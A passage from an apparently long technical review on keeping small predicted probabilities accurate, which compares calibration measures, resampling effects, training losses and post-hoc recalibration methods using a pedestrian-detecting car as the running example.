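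CDL and ECE limit each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) use two examples to show that neither limit can be improved much. In the first, the network always predicts 50% and the true frequency is 51%, so the ECE is 0.01. A user who gains 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise loses 0.02 on average by always guessing the less likely outcome. In the second, the predictions are spread evenly over almost the whole range and each is one percentage point too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but CDL is only about 0.0001. Wherever a user's threshold lies, the error puts only about 1% of the predictions on the wrong side of it, and the user loses little on each of those.

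CDL is still a poor guide for the car. By convention, it uses payoffs between 0 and 1, so the car's loss of 1,000 has to be scaled down to fit, and a CDL of 0.001 then allows a regret of 1 per object. CDL also covers users whose thresholds are very different from the car's. In the last table, the first network has a CDL of about 0.0001 and the third about 0.004, because the third network's error causes a larger loss for someone with a threshold just below 49%. Choosing by CDL would therefore favor the first network over the third, which is the same mistake as choosing by ECE, but by a wider margin.

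#### What the measures need in data and computation

Hu and Wu can compute CDL efficiently with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, if the predictions take a limited number of values. Estimating it from a sample is much harder. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a perfectly calibrated network whose predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Because each prediction occurs only once in any sample, someone who knew the outcomes could "correct" every prediction to 0 or 1 to match its outcome. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

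CDL compares the predictions with the best possible adjustment of them, even one that turns 0.0100% into 5% and 0.0101% into zero. One remedy is to allow only a chosen class of adjustments, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) do in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. They prove that the number of cases needed to estimate this restricted loss depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of predictions that the adjustments, combined with a threshold, can divide into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. If the dimension is d, roughly d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, and at least about √d are necessary.

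For adjustments that never reverse the order of two predictions, d is 1. No such adjustment can make a user act on the lower of two predictions but not the higher. The restricted loss is then easy to estimate and compute. Gopalan and colleagues extend this result to adjustments that cross any given threshold only a limited number of times.

No finite sample is enough for smooth adjustments, which change no faster than the prediction itself. A smooth curve can stay very close to the threshold and still cross it any number of times, and each crossing reverses a decision. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* also proves a result about isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits an order-preserving adjustment. With enough data, it finds a single adjustment that is about as good as any other order-preserving one, whatever the user's costs.

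However, the restricted loss omits harm that can be corrected only by reversing the order of two probabilities. For example, the network might give people in carnival costumes 0.001% and plastic bags 0.01%, even though the costumes are the more dangerous case.

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all adjustments but change how people use the predictions. The user rounds each prediction to a grid of equally spaced values, randomly up or down in a way that keeps the average the same, and acts on the rounded number. Many cases then share each value, so fewer spurious corrections can be found in hindsight. The resulting measure, *soft-binned CDL*, uses a grid spacing that balances rounding error against the miscalibration found. If its value is α, a user who rounds as prescribed loses at most 4α to miscalibration.

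Their comparison of measures includes the *cutoff calibration error*. This is the largest difference between the predicted and actual numbers of events in any range of predictions, as a share of all cases.

| Measure | Whom a low value protects | Estimation error with T cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | anyone who acts on the predictions as they are | does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | the same people, but only against order-preserving corrections | about 1/√T |
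| ECE with bins | anyone who rounds the predictions first | about 1/∛T |
| Soft-binned CDL | anyone who rounds the predictions first | about 1/√T, times a logarithm |

In their experiments the cutoff error no longer tracked users' losses when the best correction was not order-preserving, and soft-binned CDL still did.

For a rare danger, though, the new measure is still too hard to estimate precisely. Soft-binned CDL would have to be below 0.000025 to guarantee that the car's average regret is below 0.1 per object. The error in estimating it from T cases is about 1/√T, so confirming such a small value would take more than a billion cases. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the same guarantee can do much better than 1/√T, so the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every possible user.

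Equal spacing is also too coarse near zero. On a grid with 512 steps, the two lowest values are 0 and about 0.2%, so an object at 0.15%, for which the car should stop, is rounded down to 0 almost a quarter of the time. A designer who knows the costs, even if only to within a factor of ten, does better to measure regret over the range of thresholds those costs imply.

### Different risks behind the same score

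None of these measures includes the harm from giving the same score to objects that differ in risk. The earlier network that gave every object the base rate has an ECE and a CDL of zero, but its regret is 0.40 per object.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) split regret into two parts. The first comes from miscalibration and disappears if the user replaces each score with the observed frequency of the event among cases with that score, then applies the usual threshold. They prove that no other rule based on the score alone does better. The second part comes from *grouping loss*, the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score.

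The variance alone does not determine the regret, because what matters is how many cases lie on the other side of the threshold from the group's average, and how far. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive limits. If a group has an average probability c and a grouping loss V, its regret after recalibration is at least

(F + M) × (V − V₀), or zero if V is below V₀

and at most

½(F + M) × (√(V + (c − p*)²) − |c − p*|)

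Here V₀ is the largest variance possible without regret. It equals c(p* − c) if c is below the threshold and (1 − c)(c − p*) if c is above it. V₀ is zero at the threshold, so any variation within the group causes regret there, but the same variation may cause none far from the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe the limits as informative, which is true for thresholds near 50% but much less so for the car. The base-rate network has a grouping loss of 0.00000225, which puts its regret between 0.002 and 0.54 per object. The same average and variance could arise if two objects in a million were certain to be people and about half of the others lay exactly at the threshold. A regret of 0.002 would be negligible, but 0.54 would be more than half the cost of stopping for everything. To find out where in that range the regret lies, an engineer has to identify the objects that carry the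 risk.

The experiments tested whether estimates of the two kinds of regret can predict how much a correction will gain. They covered hate speech detection with six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. The estimated regret from miscalibration predicted the gain from isotonic regression well, accounting for 88% of the variation in the gains (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other calibration errors were very poor predictors of the gain.

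The researchers estimated the further gain from methods that go beyond recalibration as the midpoint between the two limits. This estimate predicted the actual gain with an r² of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for the calibration errors, the Brier score and a common measure of ranking. The gains tended to be larger than estimated because the method detects only part of the grouping loss. The sum of the two estimates predicted the total gain from fine-tuning a model's last layer with an r² of 0.83.

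Isotonic regression improved decisions more than any of the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. Fine-tuning and stacking improved decisions even more. Stacking trains a second model on the inputs and the first model's predictions, and one version took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. These results favour measuring regret at the relevant threshold over using ECE, but the lowest threshold tested was ten times as high as the car's. The calibration estimate also used 15 bins with equal numbers of cases, so a dangerous group that made up one case in 1,000 would have shared its bin with many harmless cases.

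### Calibrating within groups

*Multicalibration* is a less demanding way to reduce grouping loss. It requires predictions to be calibrated both overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease model that is calibrated for the whole population but not for the few patients with a certain medical history. Because there are so few of them, the error barely changes the overall calibration figure, but nobody should use the model to make decisions about these patients.

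Perez-Lebel and colleagues built a correction of this kind. They divide the inputs into regions and replace each prediction with the observed frequency among cases with the same score in the same region. If the frequencies are exact, decisions based on the result are at least as good as those based on ordinary recalibration. In the experiments, the method produced smaller gains than fine-tuning or stacking, but it required much less computation and reused the regions already needed to estimate the grouping loss. For the base-rate network, two regions would be enough. Separating the dim upright shapes from everything else would change the 0.05% prediction to 0.5% for those shapes and zero for the rest, so the car would stop for the shapes.

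The engineer has to find those regions, and each must contain enough cases to give a reliable frequency. Using a single region is the same as ordinary recalibration with bins, while using too many leaves too few cases in each. Hullman and colleagues consider multicalibration impractical even for problems with a moderately large number of classes, because it needs so much data. The shortage is worse when the danger is rare. The 1,000 dim shapes include about five people, so if the engineer divided them into ten regions of 100, about six would contain no person. The correction would set the probability in those six to zero, and the car would drive on although the true probability was still 0.5%.

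## Training a network without distorting its small probabilities

A correction made region by region soon runs out of people to count, so it helps if the small probabilities are already close to the truth when training ends. Most networks learn by minimising log loss. Suppose the network cannot tell the objects in some group apart, a share q of them are people, and it gives each one the probability p. The average log loss is then

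−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to the logit is p − q. Training lowers p when it is above q and raises it when it is below, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Nothing in this argument fails when q is tiny. With one person among 10,000 objects and p at 0.01%, the person pulls the logit up with a force of almost 1, and the other 9,999 objects each pull it down with a force of 0.0001.

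Log loss only modestly rewards getting a small probability right, though. Giving 0.01% to objects whose true probability is 1% adds 0.036 to their average log loss, while giving 49% to objects whose true probability is 29% adds 0.083. Only the first error changes what the car does, but if both groups are equally common, a network that can fix only one error lowers its loss more by fixing the second.

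### How overfitting pushes small probabilities down

A large network can often memorise its training objects. It can then give the five people among the 1,000 dim upright shapes a probability of almost 100% and the other 995 almost zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the training loss further, so training keeps pushing predictions towards 0 and 1. A new dim shape will probably resemble one of the 995 and get a probability far below 0.5%, the share of people among the training shapes.

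Doubling every logit squares the odds. A prediction of 49% becomes 48%, which doesn't change what the car does, but 0.5% becomes 0.0025%, and the car drives on when it should stop. A network that is overconfident in the most likely class therefore tends to give unlikely classes probabilities that are much too small.

Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 in their 110-layer network. Late in training, its log loss on the test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who kept the most accurate version would have kept an overconfident one. Stopping when the log loss on held-out data starts to rise is safer, but that loss comes mostly from common cases and may not reflect errors about a rare danger.

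Newer networks are often better calibrated, as Lane's review showed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) still describes modern deep networks as systematically overconfident, but its experiments use only ensembles of decision trees. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues trained two networks on medical data without adjusting for rare outcomes. A calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, and a model whose predictions are too extreme has a lower slope. The slope was 0.91 for an ordinary network that predicted diabetes and 0.96 for TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, which predicted raised ketone levels.

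These slopes are good, but they were measured on outcomes that occurred in 14% and 22% of cases. If a slope of 0.91 held down to a prediction of 0.01%, the true probability would be about 0.02%. That error would be acceptable for the car, but nobody has shown that the slope holds at probabilities that small.

### What resampling does to the odds

Because people are rare in the car's data, an engineer may want to rebalance the data before training. *Undersampling* drops some of the objects that are not people, and *oversampling* repeats the examples of people. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates artificial examples of people by choosing points between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in that class. *Class weights* multiply the loss on each example of a person by a constant, without changing the data.

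Take the fleet's million objects at 0.01%, 100 of them people. If the engineer keeps all the people and a random 1% of the rest, 100 people and 9,999 other objects remain. The share of people is now 0.99%, and a network that learns from these data correctly will predict 0.99%. Keeping a share β of the negatives multiplies the odds by 1/β, here 100. If the network's output is s, the probability for the original data is

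p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

The correction subtracts ln(1/β), here 4.6, from the logit. Repeating each training example of a person 100 times, or giving those examples a weight of 100, also multiplies the odds by 100, and the same subtraction undoes it. Instead of correcting the outputs, the engineer can raise the threshold from 0.1% to 9.1%. Without either change, the car would stop for every object whose true probability of being a person is above about 0.001%.

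The formula works only if the negatives are dropped at random. Engineers often keep the negatives that were hard for an earlier network to classify, and then β differs from one kind of object to another. Liu found that the formula also doesn't work for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes what the positives look like. It makes new positives by blending existing ones, and a blend of two photographs of pedestrians looks like a double exposure. The formula also assumes that the network learned the odds in the resampled data instead of memorising the examples. Even a perfect correction restores only the base rate of the original data, which may differ from the rate on the road.

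### Evidence on resampling

Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from models other than neural networks. Andersen and colleagues summarise two simulation studies. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 2022) found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate risks and did not improve discrimination. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning algorithms. Models trained on unaltered data were always calibrated at least as well as the others, and standard recalibration did not fully remove the overestimates caused by resampling.

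Andersen and colleagues then used real data from ten medical prediction tasks with 605,842 patients. They retrained published and new models after resampling the training data to equal numbers of positives and negatives, and tested them on data with the original proportions. The median change in the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures ranking, was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. For the diabetes network, undersampling lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.82 and raised the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.183.

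Their calibration intercepts, which show how far a model's logits are too high or too low on average, also allow a check of the formula. If 13.9% of people have diabetes and the training data are balanced, the logits should come out ln(86.1/13.9) = 1.82 too high. The table compares this expected shift with the measured one for four models that had intercepts near zero before resampling:

| Task and model | Expected shift | Undersampling | Repeated positives | SMOTE |
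|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, neural network | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN | 1.29 | 1.31 | −0.61 | −0.02 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 3.03 | 3.16 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Undersampling shifted all four models by almost exactly the expected amount, so subtracting one constant would correct most of the distortion. With repeated or artificial positives, the shift in TabPFN and the boosted trees was much smaller than expected or even reversed, and their calibration slopes fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. Flexible models probably memorise the copies, which makes their predictions too extreme, and subtracting a constant cannot correct that.

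Liu is less critical of SMOTE. The study tested two kinds of tree ensemble, but no neural networks, on five public datasets. The average ECE was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with repeated positives and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most unbalanced dataset, which has 34 positives among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395, while always predicting 50% would give 0.486. Liu attributes the increase to the small remaining training set, about 50 cases, because a model trained on another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having less data from the effect of shifting the odds.

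Class weights raised ECE to only 0.058 in the same experiments. This may be because the trees in one of the two ensembles grow until nearly every leaf contains a single class, at which point the weights hardly affect the result. The same mechanism wouldn't limit the effect of class weights on a network that doesn't memorise its data.

Recalibration brought the average ECE of the SMOTE models down to 0.021, well below that of the models trained on unaltered data. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the others might have done as well if recalibrated too. The ECE also used ten bins of equal width, so all predictions below 10% shared one bin, and a tenfold error at 0.1% would barely change the ECE.

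### Why rare classes suffer more from overfitting

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses linear classifiers. Its theory can apply to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers stay fixed. When a classifier has many features and few examples, it can separate the training classes perfectly, even if the classes overlap in reality. It does this by moving the training examples in the overlap out to a margin on the correct side, but it does not move new examples in this way.

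The rare class loses more because the classifier has limited freedom to move training examples, and moving the few rare ones uses less of it. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% positives, the classifier moved more than half of the training positives to the margin. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in features from a pretrained image network (555 images, 10% positives) and a language network (6,377 film reviews, 2% positives).

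In their simulations, calibration worsened as positives became rarer, with predicted probabilities increasingly too high. Part of this comes from moving the decision boundary until both classes had the same error rate, which raises the predicted probability of the rare class just as resampling does. More data per feature reduced these errors, which suggests that an engineer with few examples of people should retrain fewer parameters.

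### When resampling is worth the trouble

Resampling can make learning practical. If one object in 10,000 is a person, only about one in 39 training batches of 256 objects contains a person. Dropping 99% of the negatives also cuts the computation by almost a factor of 100, but it removes rare negatives along with common ones. If a dataset of a million objects includes 100 shop mannequins, only about one remains from which the network can learn that a mannequin is not a person.

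Rebalancing the classes sometimes also improves ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, and class weights raised it to 0.861. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling 3.7 million measurements raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened both its Brier score, from 0.016 to 0.118, and another measure of ranking that gives more weight to the rare positives.

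Other apparent benefits depend on a fixed threshold of 50%. Lyu and colleagues show that at some signal strengths, a classifier misses nearly all positives unless the engineer gives the rare class a wider margin, and then it misses almost none. But they also prove that the wider margin changes only their classifier's intercept, so moving the threshold has the same effect. The car's threshold is already far below 50%.

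Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of tabular data in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. New variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that proposed them, but independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tune the threshold. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which can put copies or blends of test cases into the training data and inflate the results. They accept that oversampling helps in some settings.

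A sensible default is to train on the original proportions and choose the threshold separately. Yi and Seo (2026) did this with boosted trees in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, even though ice formed within three hours of only about 0.9% of their 1.5 million forecast times. The engineer can also initialize a network's final logit to match the base rate, so that the network doesn't have to learn early in training that people are rare. If training still fails, the engineer can undersample at random, record β and correct the logits afterwards.

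### Floors under the small probabilities

Other common choices in training also raise small probabilities, even if the network learns its task perfectly. The table shows what it would then predict:

| True probability | 1% of negatives kept | Label smoothing of 0.1, ten classes | 0.1% of harmless objects labelled "person" | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99% | 1.009% | 0.11% | 3.4% |
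| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.09% | 0.20% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 15% |
| 49% | 99% | 45% | 49% | 49.6% |

In every column, an object at 0.01% ends up above the car's threshold, and the car stops for it.

*Label smoothing* replaces training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones to discourage overconfidence. With a smoothing of 0.1 over ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. For a class with true probability q, the network learns to output p = 0.9q + 0.01, so it gives 1% to a class that never occurs. With only two classes, this minimum is 5%. An engineer can recover q as (p − 0.01)/0.9, but the outputs must then be accurate enough to separate 1.009% from 1.09%, which correspond to an object at 0.01% and one at the 0.1% threshold. Any error larger than that gap hides the difference, and some of the recovered probabilities will be negative.

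Labelling errors have a similar effect. If annotators label a share a of harmless objects as people and overlook a share b of the real people, the network learns

p = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

Suppose one of 10,000 objects is a person, and 0.1% of the others are mislabeled as people. The labels then include about ten false people, so the network learns a probability of about 0.11% instead of the true 0.01%. Its estimate would still look correct on a test set with labels of the same quality. Rechecking the eleven or so objects labeled as people takes little work and removes most of this error.

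People whom annotators missed are harder to find because they are hidden among thousands of examples labeled as negative. If annotators miss a random 20% of people, the network's probabilities fall by only a fifth. But if they miss everyone in dark clothing at night, the network learns to give such people a probability near zero.

*Focal loss*, which researchers introduced in 2017 for object detection, reduces the influence of examples that the network already gets right. With its usual setting of γ = 2, the loss is −(1 − p)² ln p for a person and −p² ln(1 − p) for anything else. At a prediction of 3.4%, the loss from a harmless object is about a thousandth of its log loss, while a person still counts almost fully. The harmless objects therefore stop pushing the probability down long before it reaches 0.01%. The loss is lowest when

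q/(1 − q) = [p²/(1 − p) − 2p ln(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)²/p − 2(1 − p) ln p]

For small probabilities, q is roughly 3p³. Focal loss pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which can reduce overconfidence in the top class but makes the probability of a truly rare danger too high. It keeps the order of the probabilities, so the equation can convert p back to q, but the conversion magnifies errors. If p is 10% too high, q comes out about 33% too high.

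### Training for the extremes

An engineer can add a penalty for miscalibration where it matters most, instead of removing distortions. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this with UK wind speeds in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They wanted tail-calibrated forecasts, meaning that strong winds occur as often as predicted and, when they occur, are as strong as predicted. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about one observation in 40, as extreme.

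The three models forecast wind speeds at 124 weather stations three days ahead. One was a simple statistical formula, and the other two were neural networks. One network fitted a curve of fixed form to the possible wind speeds, and the other generated 250 possible speeds. All three models were first trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for whole distributions.

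Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. Each network's 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration for strong winds differed widely. Some versions of the curve-fitting network were reasonably well calibrated in the tail, while others were severely miscalibrated. If a network were chosen by its overall score, its calibration in the tail would therefore depend largely on chance.

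They then added one of two terms to the loss. The *tail penalty* measures tail miscalibration directly, by comparing the predicted and observed frequency of strong winds and the predicted and observed speeds above the limit. The *weighted score* counts the part of the CRPS above the limit more heavily. Compared with ordinary training, the average results on later data were:

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
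|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Statistical formula | weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Curve-fitting network | tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Curve-fitting network | weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generating network | tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
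| Generating network | weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The 187% increase was from a low base, because the formula had been well calibrated overall, and in absolute terms the tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. For the two networks, the weighted score was the better choice because it roughly halved the tail miscalibration with almost no deterioration elsewhere. Both terms also made the 100 versions more alike in the tail. The networks with the worst tails improved the most, while those that were already good sometimes became slightly worse.

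Penalizing errors in the predicted strength of extreme winds, but not in their frequency, made the forecasts much worse on every other measure. A car needs the frequency, because its decisions depend on how often an object is a person. The equivalent penalty would compare the number of people among the objects with low predictions to the sum of those predictions. At 0.01%, however, even 10,000 such objects would contain one person on average and often none, so the penalty would mostly reflect chance. Wessel and colleagues had the same problem at much higher frequencies. They wanted to study stronger winds but did not have enough data.

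## Correcting the probabilities after training

An engineer can also correct a trained network's outputs without changing the network. *Recalibration* fits a function to the predictions and outcomes for held-out objects, then applies it to every new prediction. Held-out data usually contain few people, so most methods allow only simple functions, and the common cases largely determine which one fits best.

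### One temperature for every prediction

Temperature scaling is the usual choice for neural networks. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The classes keep their order for each object, so accuracy stays the same. For a yes/no question, the corrected probability is σ(z/T).

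Suppose the best temperature is 1.5. A prediction of 49% has a logit of −0.04, which becomes −0.027, or 49.3%. A prediction of 0.01% has a logit of −9.21, which becomes −6.14, or 0.21%. After the correction, the car stops for the object rated 0.01%, which it previously ignored, and for every other object that the network rated above 0.003%.

A single temperature would be right if the network were overconfident to the same degree at every level, but fitting the temperature hardly tests this. Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 blurred figures and 8,000 post-like shapes. The network gives each figure a 4.7% probability of being a person, although 11.9% of them are people, and gives each post-like shape 0.01%, which is correct. The right temperature is 1.5 for the figures and 1 for the post-like shapes. Log loss over all the data is lowest at 1.39, close to the figures' temperature, because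 leaving a figure uncorrected adds 0.041 to its expected log loss, while raising a post-like shape to 0.13% adds only 0.001.

The correction lowers the total log loss by about 71 but makes the car's decisions worse. The car already stopped for every blurred figure, and now it also stops for all 8,000 post-like shapes, which adds about 7,200 to the expected cost.

A temperature below 1 is more dangerous. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) trained three networks to classify cervical cell images, using rebalanced sampling, and then fitted a temperature to each. For two of the networks, the temperature was about 0.25 on every split of the data, the lowest value the search allowed. The third network's temperature varied between 0.25 and 0.53 across splits, possibly because the calibration sets were small. In the car, a temperature of 0.25 would turn 1% into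 about one in 100 million, and the car would drive on whenever the network's original probability was below 15%.

Temperature scaling is also unsuitable for undoing resampling, because resampling adds a constant to the logits and temperature scaling divides them by one. In the earlier example with 1% of the harmless objects kept, a temperature of 0.5 correctly turns 0.99% back into 0.01%, but it turns 9.1% into 0.99%, ten times the true probability of 0.1%.

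### Curves with two or three parameters

Platt scaling adds the missing constant. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. The methods below all have a fixed formula, and the engineer fits their parameters by minimising log loss:

| Method | Corrected probability | What a small p becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | σ(z/T) | about p^(1/T) |
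| Platt | σ(αz + β) | about e^β × p^α |
| Beta | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | about e^c × p^a |
| Quadratic | σ(γz² + αz + β) | depends heavily on γ |

Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to several classes. *probly* (2026) describes it as giving each class its own scale and constant, so it can correct errors that differ between classes.

Platt scaling must use the logits. Scikit-learn, a popular software library, applies the formula to the probabilities themselves, so Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues tested both versions in a large benchmark, *CalArena* (2026). Scikit-learn's version, σ(αp + β), is nearly flat for small p. With α = 10 and β = −5, it turns 0.01% into 0.670% and 0.1% into 0.676%, so the car would stop for everything.

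Platt also softened the targets to prevent overfitting. With N₊ people and N₋ other objects, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for people instead of 1, and 1/(N₋ + 2) for other objects instead of 0. This adds roughly one imaginary person to the data, so the corrected probabilities are on average 6% too high with five real people and 67% too high with one.

Beta calibration can adjust high and low probabilities differently. With a = 1, b = 0.65 and c = 0, it lowers 99% to 95% and leaves 0.01% unchanged. A temperature that lowered 99% to 95% would raise 0.01% to 0.25%. The constant c still affects both high and low probabilities. An engineer who has data on few people with predictions near zero has little evidence for choosing a.

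Quadratic scaling did very well in the benchmark, but its squared term grows quickly as the logit falls. With γ = 0.05, α = 1 and β = 0, a prediction of 10% becomes 12%, while 0.01% becomes 0.69%. Below a logit of −10, lower predictions get higher corrected probabilities.

### How isotonic regression produces zeros

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never get a lower corrected probability. The algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the held-out objects by prediction and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and averages all their outcomes. It stops when no group has a higher average than the next one up.

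Suppose ten objects, sorted from lowest to highest prediction, have the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a person and 0 is a harmless object. The correction groups the first person with the two harmless objects just above it, and the second person with the one just above it. The corrected probabilities are 0% for the lowest three objects, 33% for the next three, 50% for the next two and 100% for the top two.

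Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly zero to every object that scores below the lowest-scoring person in the data used for fitting. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) notes that the result minimises log loss on that data, and zero is the best value for a group that contains no people. But if a person later appears among such objects, the log loss is infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova argue in *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) that this becomes almost certain as the test set grows.

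A corrected probability of zero also means that the loss from a miss has no effect on the decision. Suppose the lowest-scoring group contains 200 held-out objects, each with a true probability of 0.5% of being a person. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a person, which would make the group's corrected probability zero. The car would then drive on for all such objects in future, even if the loss from a miss were a billion. With the usual loss of 1,000, the expected loss per object would be about 4 higher than if the car stopped. New objects can also score lower than any held-out one. In the implementation that *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) used, such objects get the lowest group's value, which may be zero.

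The common remedy, as Silva Filho and colleagues describe it, is to replace 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. This makes the log loss finite, but ε then determines what the car does for the whole group. It still drives on if ε is 0.01% and stops if ε is 0.5%. A less arbitrary remedy is to add one imaginary person and one imaginary harmless object to the group. A group of 200 without a person then gets a probability of 1/202, or 0.5%, and a group of 10,000 gets 0.01%.

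Silva Filho and colleagues also point out that giving one value to a whole group increases grouping loss. An engineer can reduce this loss by drawing a smooth rising curve through the steps, an approach that *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) traces to earlier work. But if the lowest step is at zero, the curve still starts at zero.

Isotonic regression also needs more data than methods with a fixed formula. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared it with Platt scaling on boosted trees, using 32 to 8,192 calibration cases from eight problems. Platt scaling was better below about 2,000 cases. Even 2,000 cases may be far too few for the car, because only about one of them would include a person at a base rate of one in 2,000.

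### Two guesses at the outcome

Venn–Abers prediction uses isotonic regression but shows how much the answer depends on a single case. It adds the new object to the held-out data as if it were harmless, fits the isotonic curve and reads off the object's probability, p₀. It then repeats this as if the object were a person, which gives p₁. The two values form an interval, and a common way to combine them is

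p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Suppose a new object scores lower than n harmless held-out objects, and every held-out person scores higher than all n. Labelling the new object harmless gives p₀ = 0. Labelling it a person merges it with the n objects above it, which gives p₁ = 1/(n + 1), as long as the next group up has a higher frequency of people than that. The combined probability is 1/(n + 2), the same as with the two imaginary cases. If n is 100, this is almost 1% and the car stops, and it drives on only once n reaches 1,000.

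Venn–Abers prediction therefore gives cautious probabilities where data are thin, and the width of its interval shows why. If the interval runs from 0 to 1%, the held-out data are not enough to decide whether the car should stop. The method also has a mathematical guarantee of calibration, but only if the held-out and new cases are independent draws from the same source. Successive video frames of one pedestrian are not independent, so the guarantee does not cover them.

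### Correcting chosen outcomes separately

A recalibration that works on average can still leave errors in the outcomes that matter most. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, address this for forecasts of a quantity, such as a price, where the model gives a whole distribution of possible values. The engineer first divides the possible values into ranges, and then makes two corrections:

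1. *Severity.* For every past outcome in a range, take the probability that the forecast gave to that range and calculate what share of it lay below the actual value. If the forecasts are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are not, isotonic regression finds an adjustment that spreads them evenly.
2. *Frequency.* Multiply the forecast probability of each range by a constant and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Adjust the constants repeatedly until the average forecast probability of each range matches how often it occurred.

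Wessel and Allen first tested this on ten public datasets with 768 to 45,730 cases, using a linear model and a neural network. They compared it with quantile recalibration, the standard method, which makes a single adjustment to the whole distribution. On the largest dataset, the network's forecast probabilities for the five ranges were off by 9.2 percentage points on average. Quantile recalibration reduced this error only to 9.0 points, while the new method reduced it to 0.12. But each range held about a fifth of the outcomes, so none was rare.

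Their second test is closer to a rare danger. Electricity prices in Germany sometimes fall below zero, which happened in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. Wessel and Allen corrected a neural network's price forecasts for 2019 and 2020, refitting the correction every week on the previous 182 days:

| Method | Severity error, negative prices | Predicted negative hours as a share of actual ones | Overall score (CRPS) |
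|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.061 | 94% | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.064 | 97% | 2.67 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.005 | 105% | 2.70 |

The new method reduced the severity error by a factor of twelve but made the overall score about 2% worse. It hardly improved the predicted frequency of negative prices, and quantile recalibration came closest to the actual frequency. The constants match the frequency over the past 182 days, which can differ from the frequency in the next week.

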